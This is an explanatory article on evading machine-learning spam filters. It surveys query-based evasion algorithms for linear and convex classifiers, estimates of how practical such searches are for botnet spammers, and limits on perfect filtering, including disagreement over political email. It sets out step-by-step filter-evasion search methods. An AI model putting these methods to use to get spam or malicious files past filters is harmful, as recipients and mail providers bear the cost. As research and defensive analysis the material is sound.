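Lowd and Meek tested the algorithm on their two Hotmail filters, which used almost 290,000 features. A real sender couldn't guess or control most of these, so they allowed changes only to the roughly 23,000 that were English dictionary words. They also tried two shorter lists, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail and 1,000 English words picked at random. They ran the search 1,000 times for each filter and word list, starting each time from one spam and one legitimate email. They judged each result by the number of words changed, fewer being better.

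| Filter and word list | Words changed: median (maximum) | Queries: median (maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 (723) | 261,000 (6,472,000) |
| Naive Bayes, 1,000 common words | 34 (761) | 25,000 (656,000) |
| Naive Bayes, 1,000 random words | 31 (759) | 23,000 (755,000) |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 (49) | 119,000 (646,000) |
| Maximum entropy, 1,000 common words | 12 (72) | 10,000 (95,000) |
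| Maximum entropy, 1,000 random words | 12 (64) | 9,000 (78,000) |

The disguises were much closer to the best possible than the theorem guarantees. The median cost was between 10% and 17% above the MAC, and no run ended more than 50% above it. These percentages were no higher with short lists, even though the sender had to change more words, so the MAC evidently counts only words on the list he was using.

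A sender willing to change a few more words can avoid most of the queries. Against naive Bayes, testing 1,000 random words instead of the full dictionary cut the median number of queries by over 90% and required eight more word changes. Padding messages with random words had made them look more like spam to these same filters, but random words are a good starting point for a sender who can test them.

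These figures exclude the runs in which the search couldn't start, which were 16.3% of those against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. In the first stage, the sender could swap any words found in the bodies of the two messages. In the failed runs, swapping all of them didn't change the verdict, because other features, such as the subject line or the headers, outweighed the body text. Counting these failures, the chance of finding a disguise at or below the median cost was about 42% against naive Bayes and 36% against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek expected that the sender could usually start the search by changing the subject line or choosing a different pair of messages, but they didn't test this.

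The failures show how much depends on the sender's freedom to test any combination of features. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) gives an example. It places n points on a curve so that a straight line can separate any one of them from the others. A learner who can ask only about those points may need on the order of n queries to find the one that the line separates. The number can be exponentially smaller if the learner can make up new points to ask about.

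### Can a spammer afford the queries?

On a poster about the work, Lowd and Meek called the number of queries reasonable, because the sender can run many tests in parallel, and concluded that "ACRE algorithms are practical!" The number of queries a spammer would accept depends first on the size of the campaign. Lowd and Meek had judged 100,000 queries worthwhile for reaching 10 million inboxes. At that ratio, the median dictionary search against naive Bayes is worthwhile for a campaign of about 26 million messages.

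Large spam operations were well above that size. In *The Underground Economy of Spam*, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues examined servers that controlled Cutwail, a network of hijacked computers that its operators rented to spammers. The servers' records showed that mail systems had accepted 87.7 billion Cutwail messages between July 30 and August 25, 2010. At that rate, Cutwail delivered 261,000 messages in about seven seconds.

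Seeing the filter's verdicts is much harder. In Cutwail's records, only 3.5% of mail servers notified the sending computers that they had flagged a message's content as spam. To get reliable answers, the sender needs accounts behind the target filter, and Google now limits a Workspace Gmail account to receiving 60 messages a minute and 86,400 a day. At that rate, the median dictionary search against naive Bayes would take just over three days with one account, and the longest would take 75 days. With a hundred accounts, the median search would take about 45 minutes if the sender could run all the tests in parallel. One account is enough for the short word lists, since 9,000 queries take only two and a half hours.

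The sender also has to be sure that the filter is reacting to his words. If a mail system blocks a test message because of the address it came from, he learns nothing about how the filter scores the text. Stone-Gross and colleagues found that 46% of the computers in the Cutwail botnet were on at least one public blacklist within three hours of coming online, and about 75% within six.

A filter that deliberately gave some wrong answers would also increase the number of messages a sender needs. Lowd and Meek expected him to deal with this by repeating his queries. If one answer in ten were wrong at random, he would have to send each of the 261,000 queries about twenty times, and go by the majority, to expect no more than about one mistake overall. That comes to more than 5 million messages. But this defence would have a serious drawback for the filter's owner, because it would also misjudge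 a tenth of everyone's ordinary mail.

A mail provider might also notice the tests. A later review of such attacks, *Adversarial Learning: A Critical Review and Active Learning Study* (2017), argued that random queries should stand out as anomalous even if the attacker spreads them over many hijacked computers that send as few as ten each. Lowd and Meek's queries are variants of real emails, so each would look less odd, but the provider would receive a great many near-copies. Nelson and colleagues pointed out that queries built around the attacker's ideal message make his plans easier to guess.

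There is some evidence that spammers did run tests, though to check finished messages rather than to build one from thousands of yes-or-no answers, as Lowd and Meek's search does. In *Spamcraft*, Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues describe months spent inside Storm, another network of hijacked computers. Of the 188 campaign runs they identified, nine went to at most a tenth as many addresses as any other. They believed these were short trials to check whether the mail got past filters. They also noted that such trials can help the police, because the receiving addresses belong to people directly connected to the spammers.

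Cutwail's operators could test messages without sending them. Each of their control servers ran a copy of SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, and automatically checked every new message template with it. The customer could then adjust the template until it passed. These tests cost almost nothing, and no mail provider could see them or limit their number. But they showed only how SpamAssassin would score a message, so they were less useful against a provider whose filter had learned different weights.

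## What did Tygar's 2011 result show, and what does it assume?

Lowd and Meek's theorems cover only linear filters. Five years later, a Berkeley group that included J. D. Tygar proved a similar result for a much larger family of filters. Tygar's three-page article *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), which shares its title with the longer paper by Huang and colleagues, presented the result as a theoretical limit on learned filters. If a filter is convex, in a sense explained below, its designer cannot stop a sender from using binary search to find a message that gets through and is almost as good as the one he wanted to send. Tygar concluded that designers who want to do better must either use non-convex filters or rely less on learning.

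This result does not rule out a perfect filter. The proof assumes that the filter delivers some messages, and it puts an upper limit on the number of test queries the sender needs to find one close to his ideal spam. How close he can get depends on the filter. If a convex filter delivered only mail that its users wanted, the search would still succeed, but the message it found would be one they wanted.

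### Convex filters

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues proved the theorem in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010). Nelson and colleagues extended it in a longer paper on query strategies, later published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The theorem covers "convex-inducing" classifiers, for which either the blocked region or the delivered region of the space of possible messages is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, which is true of a disc but not of a crescent.

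Linear filters belong to this family because a flat surface has a convex region on each side. Some combinations of linear filters belong to it too. If a provider blocks a message only when several linear filters all flag it, the blocked region is the overlap of several convex regions, which is always convex. If one flag is enough to block a message, the delivered region is the overlap instead. The family also includes anomaly detectors that deliver everything within a certain distance of typical mail.

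A filter falls outside the family if both regions have gaps. For example, it might deliver messages with one or two links and messages with more than ten, but block the rest.

### Why testing the corners is enough

As in Lowd and Meek's work, the sender's cost is the size of each change times that feature's weight, added up over all D features. The messages with a cost of at most C form a ball, in the mathematical sense, around the ideal message, but this ball has corners. With two features, each with a weight of 1, it is a diamond with four corners. At each corner, the sender has changed only one feature, raising or lowering it as far as C allows. With D features there are 2D corners.

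Suppose the blocked region is convex, and the sender finds that the filter blocks all 2D corners. It must then block every other message in the ball as well:

1. Take a budget of 4 and a message that raises x₁ by 3 and x₂ by 1. This message lies on the straight line between the corners (4, 0) and (0, 4). The filter blocks both corners, so it blocks everything on the line between them.
2. With more features, any message that uses up the budget is a weighted average of corners. Each weight is the share of the budget that goes to that feature. A convex region contains every weighted average of its points, so the filter blocks this message too.
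3. A message that costs less than the full budget lies on a line between the ideal message and one that uses up the budget. The filter blocks both ends of that line, and therefore everything on it.

If the filter blocks all the corners, the minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is more than C. If it delivers at least one, the sender has a message that gets through at a cost of C, so the MAC is at most C. Either way, the sender needs no more than 2D queries to learn whether the MAC is more than C.

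The ball has few corners because the sender cares about the sum of the sizes of his changes. If he cared only about the largest change, the ball would be a cube, which has 2ᴰ corners. For 100 features, that is more than 10³⁰ corners, compared with 200 for the diamond.

### A worked search

The sender begins with an upper and a lower bound on the MAC. Any delivered message he already has provides an upper bound. At each step he multiplies the two bounds, takes the square root, and tests the corners at that cost. The result replaces one of the bounds. He stops when the upper bound is at most 1 + ε times the lower one. If the bounds start at U and B, this takes

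L = ⌈log₂( log₂(U/B) / log₂(1 + ε) )⌉

steps, where the outer brackets mean rounding up.

For example, a filter might use two features and block a message when 2x₁ + x₂ is under 10. The ideal message is at the origin, each unit of change costs 1, and the sender wants to get within 10% of the MAC. He knows that a message at (8, 8), which costs 16, gets through and that no message costing 1 or less does. The formula gives five steps. The corner that raises x₁ always does best, because the filter counts x₁ twice as heavily as x₂.

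| Cost tested | 2x₁ + x₂ at the best corner | Result | The MAC is now between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | All four corners blocked | 4 and 16 |
| 8 | 16 | Best corner delivered | 4 and 8 |
| 5.66 | 11.3 | Best corner delivered | 4 and 5.66 |
| 4.76 | 9.5 | All four corners blocked | 4.76 and 5.66 |
| 5.19 | 10.4 | Best corner delivered | 4.76 and 5.19 |

The upper bound is now 9% above the lower one, so he stops and sends (5.19, 0). The lowest-cost message that gets through is (5, 0), with a cost of 5, so the cost of his message is less than 4% above the minimum.

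This search takes 11 queries, compared with 20 if the sender tested all four corners at each of the five steps. Once the filter delivers one corner, he doesn't need to test the others at that distance from the ideal message, and he can permanently drop any direction where the filter has just blocked him at that distance. The filter blocks both that corner and the ideal message, so it blocks everything between them, and he has no reason to look further out.

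The sender does not need the starting bounds. If he has no lower bound, he can test rapidly shrinking costs until the filter blocks every corner. If he has no delivered message, he can test rapidly growing costs until a message gets through.

### How many queries the search takes

The basic search takes at most 2D queries per step, or 2DL in total. The faster version by Nelson and colleagues takes on the order of L + √L·D queries. The sender picks one direction and takes about √L steps of binary search along it before testing the others at the new lower bound. If the filter blocks his messages in all of them, he has made several steps of progress with only slightly more queries than one step of the basic search takes. If it delivers a corner in another direction, he can drop at least the direction he started with.

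The improvement matters more in theory than in practice, because L is usually small. With 1,000 features, a ten-step search takes at most 20,000 queries in the basic version and 18,010 in the improved one. For a seven-step search, the maximums are 14,000 in the basic version and 14,007 in the improved one.

No method can do much better, though. Nelson and colleagues proved that any search needs at least max(D, L) queries in the worst case. To see why it needs D, suppose the sender has made fewer than D queries, and the filter has blocked every one that costs less than his upper bound. The blocked points all lie in a flat slice of the space. The filter might block everything up to the upper bound, or it might block only that slice and the small ball he already knew about. He cannot tell which from his queries, and no message is near-optimal in both cases. The search needs L queries because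 each answer can at best halve the remaining uncertainty, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The upper limits hold even for a filter that makes up its answers during the search to prolong it, as long as all its answers are consistent with some convex blocked region. The designer may raise the MAC by choosing a different convex blocked region, but this cannot stop the search, because the number of queries needed stays within these limits.

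### Evading a filter without learning its boundary

Lowd and Meek's algorithm for continuous features measured every weight of the filter. For convex filters in general, the equivalent would be learning the filter's whole boundary, which is impractical for a sender. Nelson and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Rademacher and Goyal that the number of queries needed to learn the boundary of a convex region can grow exponentially with D.

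The sender can find a near-optimal message without learning the filter's boundary. After the 11 queries in the example, he knows that the filter delivers (5.19, 0) and blocks everything that costs 4.76 or less. He doesn't know that the boundary is straight, or whether the filter would deliver (0, 12). Many curved boundaries would fit the same answers, but his message is near-optimal for all of them, so he doesn't need to work out which boundary the filter has.

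A designer therefore gains little by making a convex boundary complicated. For linear filters, however, learning the boundary takes as many queries as evading it, as Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues note in *Classifier Evasion*, a short paper on open problems.

### When only the delivered region is convex

Testing corners doesn't work if the convex region is the one the filter delivers. Suppose a filter delivers only messages within a distance of 1 of (3, 3). It blocks all four corners at a cost of 6, but it delivers (3, 3), which also has a cost of 6.

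For such filters, Nelson and colleagues adapted a randomized method that Bertsimas and Vempala published in 2004. To find out whether any delivered message costs C or less, the sender starts from a message he knows gets through and takes a random walk inside the delivered region. After on the order of D³ steps, he reaches an almost random point in the region, and he collects on the order of D such points. If one of them costs C or less, the search ends. Otherwise he makes a flat cut through their average and discards the side that cannot contain a message that costs C or less. With high probability, each cut removes at least a third of the region. If he finds no such message after on the order of D cuts, very probably none exists.

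Multiplying these numbers gives about D⁵ queries, leaving out logarithmic factors. This is polynomial, so it counts as efficient under the theorem, but for 1,000 features it comes to 10¹⁵ queries. At the rate recorded in August 2010, the Cutwail botnet would have taken about 800 years to deliver that many messages. A sender who doesn't know which region is convex can run both searches, but he may need as many queries as the slow one takes.

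Delivering only what resembles ordinary mail therefore seems much safer than blocking only what resembles known spam, but there are two reasons for caution. First, D⁵ queries are known to be enough, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Second, a sender who just wants to get through can draw a line from any delivered message to his ideal spam and look for the point where the verdict changes. The line leaves a convex delivered region only once, so binary search finds that point in a few queries. The resulting message may have a cost far above the MAC, but it might still work as an advertisement.

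This kind of convexity can also help the designer. Pfrommer (2023), in *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks*, described a classifier that computes features from its input and passes them to a learned convex function. Suppose it blocks a message when the function is positive. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so if a spam message scores 6 and the tangent plane there falls by at most 2 for each unit of change, the score stays positive for any change of less than 3 units. The designer can therefore calculate, for every blocked message, a distance within which no disguise will work, though a larger disguise still might. The guarantee covers only blocked messages, which suits spam filtering because spammers want their spam to pass as legitimate.

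### What the sender has to know and control

The theorem assumes that the filter stays the same throughout the search. If the provider retrains it halfway through, bounds found earlier may no longer hold. Cutwail's operators were aware of the general problem. The manual they gave their customers, which Iedemska, Stringhini and colleagues translated in *The Tricks of the Trade*, advised keeping each mailing short so that filters would have less time to update their patterns.

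*Classifier Evasion* leaves open whether near-optimal evasion is possible against a filter that retrains on the test queries. Nelson and colleagues noted that many of the queries fall in the region of legitimate mail, so a filter that learns to treat them all as spam will start to produce false positives. They also considered filters that answer partly at random. The sender then learns less from each answer, but they knew of no proof that he would need more queries.

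The sender must also be able to make every query the search requires. With the roughly 23,000 dictionary words that Lowd and Meek used, a seven-step search takes at most 322,000 queries. That is similar to the numbers in their experiments, and feasible for a large campaign if the provider allows that many tests.

The filter's answers also have to be right. Suppose in the worked example the filter delivered (4, 0) by mistake. The sender would take 4 as an upper bound, find nothing below 4 that gets through, and end up with (4, 0), which the filter normally blocks. He could discover the mistake by sending the message again, but would then have to redo most of the search.

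The spammer must know which features the filter uses, though he doesn't have to be able to change them all. If he refuses to alter his web address, for instance, he leaves the directions that would change it out of the search, which then finds the best disguise that keeps the address. But there may be no such disguise, as Lowd and Meek found in the runs where changing the body text was not enough.

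Features that the sender can change without penalty cause a different problem. The ball has no corners in those directions, because he can move any distance along them. Nelson and colleagues suggest adding a small artificial penalty for changing such features and lowering it with each new search. This may find a good message, but it isn't guaranteed to.

For email, the most doubtful assumption is that the sender can produce a message with any combination of feature values. In the worked example, one corner has an x₁ of −4, and the search ends at an x₁ of 5.19. If x₁ is the number of times a word appears, neither message can exist. The corner search doesn't apply to filters that record only whether a word is present. If such a filter is linear, the sender can still use Lowd and Meek's algorithm, which has a factor-of-two guarantee. According to *Classifier Evasion*, this was the only known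 result of its type outside the convex family.

A sender may be unable to combine feature values that are each possible on their own. For example, adding the phrase "free money" also adds the word "free". Nelson and colleagues noted that some combinations of values correspond to no email, while several emails can have the same values. They considered it difficult in general to work backwards from feature values to a text, as the sender must.

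### Filters that are hard to search

Some filters resist any search, such as Lowd and Meek's filter that delivers only two messages, one of which the sender already has. Suppose there are 100 possible words, each present or absent, and the other message differs from the sender's ideal spam in ten of them. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose those ten words, and each failed query rules out only one.

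Two linear filters are enough to build this example. One gives a message a point for every word on which it matches the first delivered message, and lets it through only if it scores 100. The other does the same with the second delivered message. The combined filter delivers any message that either one would let through.

If features could take any value, the blocked region would be convex and the corner search would work. The sender could pick a word that the secret message contains and raise its value until it made up for all the mismatches. He cannot do this when a word can only be present or absent, so the realisability assumption makes an otherwise easy search hopeless.

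Stevens and Lowd (2013), in *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers*, studied such combinations with discrete features and proved that the sender may need exponentially many queries in the worst case. But they found that if the component filters use separate sets of features, he can evade the combination efficiently by adapting the attacks on single linear filters.

These results give designers limited reassurance, because a filter that delivers only two messages is useless, and a worst-case theorem doesn't show that a filter trained on real mail would be nearly as hard to search.

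Knowing the filters completely doesn't always make the problem easy either. Perdomo and Singer (2019) studied an attacker who wants one change that works against several known classifiers. Finding the best change is NP-hard in general, even if all the classifiers are linear. Their algorithms still worked well in experiments on images, against linear classifiers and deep neural networks.

The search can also become hard because of how the sender measures his costs. Under Euclidean cost, he squares the changes, adds them up and takes the square root, so many small changes are cheaper than one large one. The ball is then round. Suppose he tests many points on its surface and the filter blocks them all. A convex blocked region must contain everything between those points, but it can still leave gaps just under the surface, and a delivered message may be in one of them. To rule this out he has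 to cover the whole surface densely with tests. Nelson and colleagues proved that when the blocked region is convex, this takes at least

[ (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1) ]^((D − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case. For 100 features and a margin of 10%, that is about 10³⁷. Merely getting within twice the MAC could take more than a million. The ordinary corner search remains cheap, but with 100 features it guarantees only a cost within ten times the MAC.

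This bound applies to convex filters as a family, but it does not apply to linear filters specifically. A sender can learn a linear filter's weights and calculate the smallest change under either distance measure. In the worked example, the Euclidean answer is (4, 2), at a distance of 4.47.

A designer can't control how spammers measure their costs. Nelson and colleagues considered the summed cost natural for email because it resembles a count of edits. The exponential bound therefore offers a spam filter little protection.

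### Do spammers test their mail first?

The best evidence about real senders comes from Cutwail, a botnet whose rental service included routine testing. Cutwail checked templates with SpamAssassin. Stone-Gross and colleagues found that each of its hijacked computers also regularly looked itself up in several public blacklists and reported the result to its control server.

None of this is near-optimal evasion, since nobody was looking for the smallest change. The manual's advice was also informal. According to Iedemska and colleagues, it recommended writing as if to a friend and suggested that HTML could help a message get past content filters. The manual contained a good deal of mathematics about how many computers a mailing needed, but it was wrong in several places. Iedemska and colleagues concluded that successful spammers must have relied on experience.

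One possible reason is that better wording would not have fixed most of the failures Cutwail's customers could see. Mail servers accepted only 30.3% of the messages the botnet tried to deliver. Invalid addresses accounted for 53.3% of the errors, and blacklisting for 16.9%. However, these records don't show what happened to a message after a server accepted it, and a content filter may well have moved it to the spam folder.

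A sender with a private copy of a filter can also learn more than he could from a test account, because he can see the scores as well as the verdicts. *Classifier Evasion* points out that a sender who sees the scores of a linear filter needs only D + 1 queries to work out the whole filter. In the worked example, he would need three queries, one at the origin and one with each feature raised by 1. The paper also left open how well such a copy can guide a search against the real filter.

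### Filters that are not convex

Using non-convex filters, as Tygar suggested, does remove the sender's guarantee. A non-convex filter can have many separate places where every small change makes the disguise worse, and a search can get stuck in any of them. If the delivered region is in several pieces, a tiny piece could be right next to the ideal spam without any test revealing it. Nelson and colleagues thought near-optimal evasion was probably impossible for such filters in general, unless the sender could exploit something about how they were built.

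But a sender can evade a filter without getting close to the MAC, and researchers have done this with several kinds of non-convex model. *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, which Weilin Xu presented in 2016, dealt with programs that detect malicious PDF files, including Gmail's. To look for versions of a malicious file that the detector would accept, Xu used genetic programming, which repeatedly makes random changes and keeps the most promising variants. Every variant is a real file, so Xu didn't have to work backwards from feature values.

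An attacker who knows the model can sometimes find the smallest change that alters its classification. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, a later paper that Tygar co-wrote, showed how to do this for boosted trees and random forests. These models combine the predictions of many decision trees, so their boundaries are far from convex. One of the paper's two algorithms finds the smallest change by turning the search into an optimization problem that a standard solver can handle. The other is faster but doesn't guarantee the smallest change. In tests on handwritten digits, both kinds of model were easy to evade.

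## Do any other arguments rule out a perfect filter?

The evasion theorems limit how many tests a sender needs to get past a filter. They don't show that every filter must make mistakes, which would rule out a perfect one. Researchers have tried to show this using the overlap between spam and legitimate email, disagreement among readers, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and the theory of computation.

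### When spam and ham look the same

If a spam message and a legitimate one are identical, a filter that sees nothing else has to treat them the same way, and will get one of them wrong. To work out how much this costs over all mail, let s(x) be the share of spam that consists of message x, and h(x) the share of ham. Let φ(x) be the probability that the filter blocks x, which for most filters is either 0 or 1. The filter then catches a share Σ φ(x)s(x) of the spam and blocks a share Σ φ(x)h(x) of the ham, so

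catch rate − false-positive rate = Σ φ(x) [s(x) − h(x)]

To make this sum as large as possible, a filter should block every message that is more common in spam than in ham, and deliver the rest. The maximum is called the total variation distance between spam and ham:

TV = Σ max(s(x) − h(x), 0) = ½ Σ |s(x) − h(x)|

The two forms are equal because s and h each add up to 1, so the positive differences are as large in total as the negative ones. The distance is 0 if spam and ham are distributed identically, and 1 if no message ever occurs as both. For any filter,

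catch rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

If the distance is 0.99 and the filter may block 0.1% of ham, it can catch at most 99.1% of spam, however it is designed. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) quotes this limit as Le Cam's lemma, under which the two error rates add up to at least 1 − TV, where TV is the distance, so a perfect filter needs a distance of exactly 1.

The bound can be far too optimistic. Suppose that 1% of spam and 1% of ham consist of short notes with a link, that nobody can tell the spam notes from the ham notes, and that all other spam is easy to recognize. The distance is 0.99. A filter that blocks all the other spam and a random tenth of the notes loses 0.1% of ham and catches 99.1% of spam, which is the maximum the bound allows. If spammers then send only such notes, the distance is still 0.99, because a filter that blocked every note would catch all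 the spam and lose 1% of the ham. But a filter that may lose only 0.1% of ham can block only one note in ten, so it catches 10% of the spam, while the bound remains 99.1%.

This inequality is best known from a dispute about detecting machine-written text. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) used it to derive an upper limit on a common measure of accuracy, the probability that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human one. The limit is ½ + TV − TV²/2, and they constructed a case in which a detector reaches it. When the distance is 0.99, the limit is 0.99995. A detector can therefore score almost perfectly on this measure even though its two error rates always add up to at least 1%.

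A spam filter's designer is in a worse position than the designer of such a detector. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that a detector's designer can query AI systems to find out how they write. A filter's designer can't get next month's spam in advance, and spammers can reduce the distance between spam and ham by writing more like ordinary correspondents. As Graham pointed out long ago, though, the message still has to make its pitch. This limits how closely spammers can imitate ham, since a perfect copy would reduce the distance to zero but wouldn't sell anything.

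The distance also depends on what information the filter uses. A filter that records which words are present but not their order may create an overlap that the full text doesn't have. Extra information can never reduce the distance, because the filter can ignore it.

In the example, suppose the filter can also check whether the recipient has ever written to the sender. If nine in ten of the legitimate notes come from people the recipient has written to, and none of the spam does, the filter can block only the notes from other senders. Its catch rate then rises from 10% to 100%, and it still loses only 0.1% of ham, even though the text of the notes is as ambiguous as before.

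A provider can also judge many messages together. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that small differences add up. If single texts from two sources are a distance δ apart, then collections of n independent texts are at least 1 − 2·exp(−nδ²/2) apart. With δ = 0.1, one message is very little evidence of its source, but for a thousand messages from the same source the distance is at least 0.986. To use this on email, the provider must know which messages belong together, and spammers make that difficult by sending from thousands of hijacked computers. The bound also assumes that the messages are independent, which copies of one template aren't, although their number is itself a sign of bulk mail.

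Nobody can measure the distance for real mail directly, because most long messages occur only once and a simple count would find no overlap. A filter's performance gives a lower bound. If it catches 99% of spam and blocks 0.1% of ham, the distance for the information it uses must be at least 0.989. But to show that the distance is less than 1, someone has to find messages that really are both spam and ham.

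### When readers disagree

Such messages are easy to find because people want different things. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail*, by Yih, McCann and Kolcz, uses the name "gray mail" for messages that could reasonably be considered either spam or good. Users often disagree about them, which makes filters harder to train and test. The paper compares four ways of detecting gray mail automatically. The most reliable training examples were mass mailings that some users had labelled as spam and others as good.

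Suppose a shop sends the same newsletter to 1,000 people, and 600 of them want it. A filter that gives everyone the same verdict will produce 400 false negatives if it delivers the newsletter, or 600 false positives if it blocks it. Better text analysis can't help, because every copy has the same text. This is the overlap argument again, with the reader's identity as the missing information.

Some of the conflicting labels are mistakes or changes of mind. People who are tired of a newsletter often report it as spam instead of unsubscribing, and some people press the wrong button. Wrong labels would make even a perfect filter appear to make mistakes in a test. If 1% of the labels in a test collection are wrong, the filter's measured error rate would be 1%.

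In the United States, disagreement about gray mail has turned into a political dispute over how Gmail treats campaign messages. The best data come from the 2020 election. Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, opened 102 accounts with Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo and signed each up for mail from both presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. They collected 318,108 emails over five months. In accounts that nobody touched, Gmail sent 67.6% of the Republican mail and 8.2% of the Democratic mail to the spam folder. Outlook sent 75.4% of the Republican mail and 95.8% of the Democratic mail to spam. Yahoo also sent a larger share of the Democratic mail to spam, by about 14 percentage points.

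How many of these verdicts were wrong depends on the definition of spam. The researchers had signed up for all of this mail, so if spam has to be unsolicited, every message in the spam folder was a false positive. They quote Google's definition of spam as any content that the user doesn't want. Under that definition, the verdicts for the untouched accounts were neither right nor wrong, because those accounts had no user to want or reject the mail.

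In other accounts, Iqbal and colleagues acted like readers with firm opinions. Every five days they moved all the campaign mail either from the inbox to the spam folder or from the spam folder to the inbox. Gmail responded strongly:

| What the account holder did | Democratic mail in spam | Republican mail in spam |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Moved everything to spam, five times | 54.2% | 83.9% |
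| Moved everything to the inbox, five times | 0% | 5.3% |

Just reading the mail made almost no difference. Moving mail out of the spam folder had little effect in Outlook, where the percentage marked as spam fell by only about 5 points for Democrats and 8 for Republicans. So in 2020 readers could largely determine which campaign mail Gmail treated as spam, but they had very little influence over Outlook. Even in Gmail, someone who had rejected every campaign message five times still found nearly half of the Democratic ones in the inbox.

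Iqbal and colleagues also compared Republican and Democratic emails that were similar in length, links, wording and other features. The gap in Gmail remained above 40 points, which they took as evidence that the sender's affiliation mattered. But the comparison didn't account for how the campaigns had obtained their addresses or how many earlier recipients had complained. The researchers also left out the identity of the sending servers, because most campaigns used the same few large marketing companies, and the servers can't be used to infer much about how an individual campaign behaves.

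Later evidence suggests that this omission matters. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote to Google's chief executive about reports that Gmail was flagging messages from WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, while letting through those from its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. Krebs on Security (2025) asked two companies that run spam traps, which are addresses set up to catch unsolicited mail. Both found that WinRed's mail hit their traps far more often than ActBlue's. Raymond Dijkxhoorn, the head of one of them, the blocklist operator SURBL, said the company didn't care whether the content was political: "It's the mechanics, they should not end up in spamtraps."

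No one signs up for mail with a trap address, so these hits are good evidence that senders were using harvested or purchased lists. They don't show that everyone on those lists objected. The same appeal can be spam at a trap address and welcome to a supporter who signed up for it, so a filter that relies on the sender's reputation will sometimes block mail the supporter wanted.

The Republican National Committee sued Google in 2022, claiming that Gmail had diverted its mail to spam for a short period each month. A district judge dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* in January 2026. Neither court decided whether Gmail's filter was fair. The appeals court treated filtering as a service that Google provides to its users, and the committee wasn't one of them. It also warned that imposing a duty of care towards senders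 could discourage useful filtering.

Google has twice tried to settle this disagreement with special rules for political campaigns. For a 2022 pilot, Google (2022) proposed using a prominent notice on the first email from each participating campaign to ask readers whether they wanted more. This is the most direct way to deal with disagreement, because readers supply the label that the filter lacks. Bloomberg Government reported in *Google Can Alter Spam Filter for Political Emails, FEC Decides* that the Federal Election Commission approved the plan, although thousands of commenters, including the Democratic National Committee, wanted the filter left unchanged. Google ended the pilot after a few months.

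A new version of the program began on September 8, 2026, two months before the midterm elections. Campaigns have to verify who they are and keep the share of their emails that users report as spam below 0.3%. *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), which first appeared in the New York Times, reports that the program lets them bypass the filter more easily. Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic strategist, predicted in the report that users would be "flooded with unwanted political spam". Will Kiley, of the Republicans' House campaign committee, said it would "let voters hear from the candidates they choose to follow". Both may be right, for different readers.

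Accounts also differ on what campaigns gain from Gmail's program. Cocito (2026), in *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, a guide from the campaign-software company NGP VAN, wrote that the program is not an allowlist and doesn't bypass the filter or guarantee inbox placement. But the guide also said that mail from a suspended campaign becomes subject to Gmail's "standard filtering", which implies that participants get something better. Spam Resource's *Google Resurrects Its Verified Political Sender Program* (2026) called the requirements solid on paper but raised concerns about lax enforcement.

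Google's *Email sender guidelines* apply the 0.3% limit to senders in general, not just political campaigns. The limit shows how a provider handles disagreement in practice. A campaign that sends a million emails can collect nearly 3,000 spam reports and stay within the rules, and readers who delete its mail without reporting it don't count towards the limit. Google told Engadget, for *Gmail verification program lets political campaigns escape its spam filter* (2026), that users can still report a message, block its sender or unsubscribe. Users can take these steps only after an unwanted message has arrived.

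Personal filters avoid the errors that come from giving different readers the same verdict. The newsletter can go to the 600 people who want it and not to the other 400. But each filter still has to learn its reader's wishes. It has no labels for a new account, can only guess about a new sender, and can't detect that a reader has lost interest until the reader acts on it. Disagreement among readers therefore rules out a perfect filter that treats everyone alike, but not a perfect filter for one reader, if that reader has settled preferences and the filter can learn them before the mail arrives.

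### Errors close to most messages

Even for a single reader with fixed preferences, a filter that is right 99.9% of the time might be easy to evade if every other message is close to one of its few errors. In some high-dimensional spaces, this is unavoidable because of a phenomenon called concentration of measure.

If you toss 10,000 fair coins, the number of heads will be between 4,850 and 5,150 about 99.7% of the time. About half of all possible sequences have at least 5,000 heads, and you can give almost any other sequence that many by turning over at most 150 coins, or 1.5% of them. Similarly, you can move most sequences into any other collection that isn't extremely rare by turning over a small share of the coins, though that share may be somewhat larger than 1.5%.

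Mahloujifar and colleagues (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, applied this to the collection of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. If the space is concentrated and the errors aren't extremely rare, most inputs are close to an error. For n features that vary independently and a filter with an error rate of ρ, a standard inequality guarantees that all but a share δ of messages lie within

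√(n/2) · ( √ln(1/ρ) + √ln(1/δ) )

changes of an error. Take the 23,000 dictionary words that Lowd and Meek used as features and a filter that misjudges 1% of messages. Then 99% of all messages are within 460 word changes of one that the filter gets wrong. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises this number only to 512, so a large gain in accuracy buys very little safety.

Other results apply even if the classifier makes no errors at the start. Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth process generates the data from a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. Let L be the most that the process's output can change when the random numbers move by one unit. If no class takes up more than half of the data, then for over 80% of inputs a change of size 2L is enough to alter the verdict of any classifier. With 100 random numbers, a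 typical list is about 10 units from the origin, so a shift of 2 units is fairly small.

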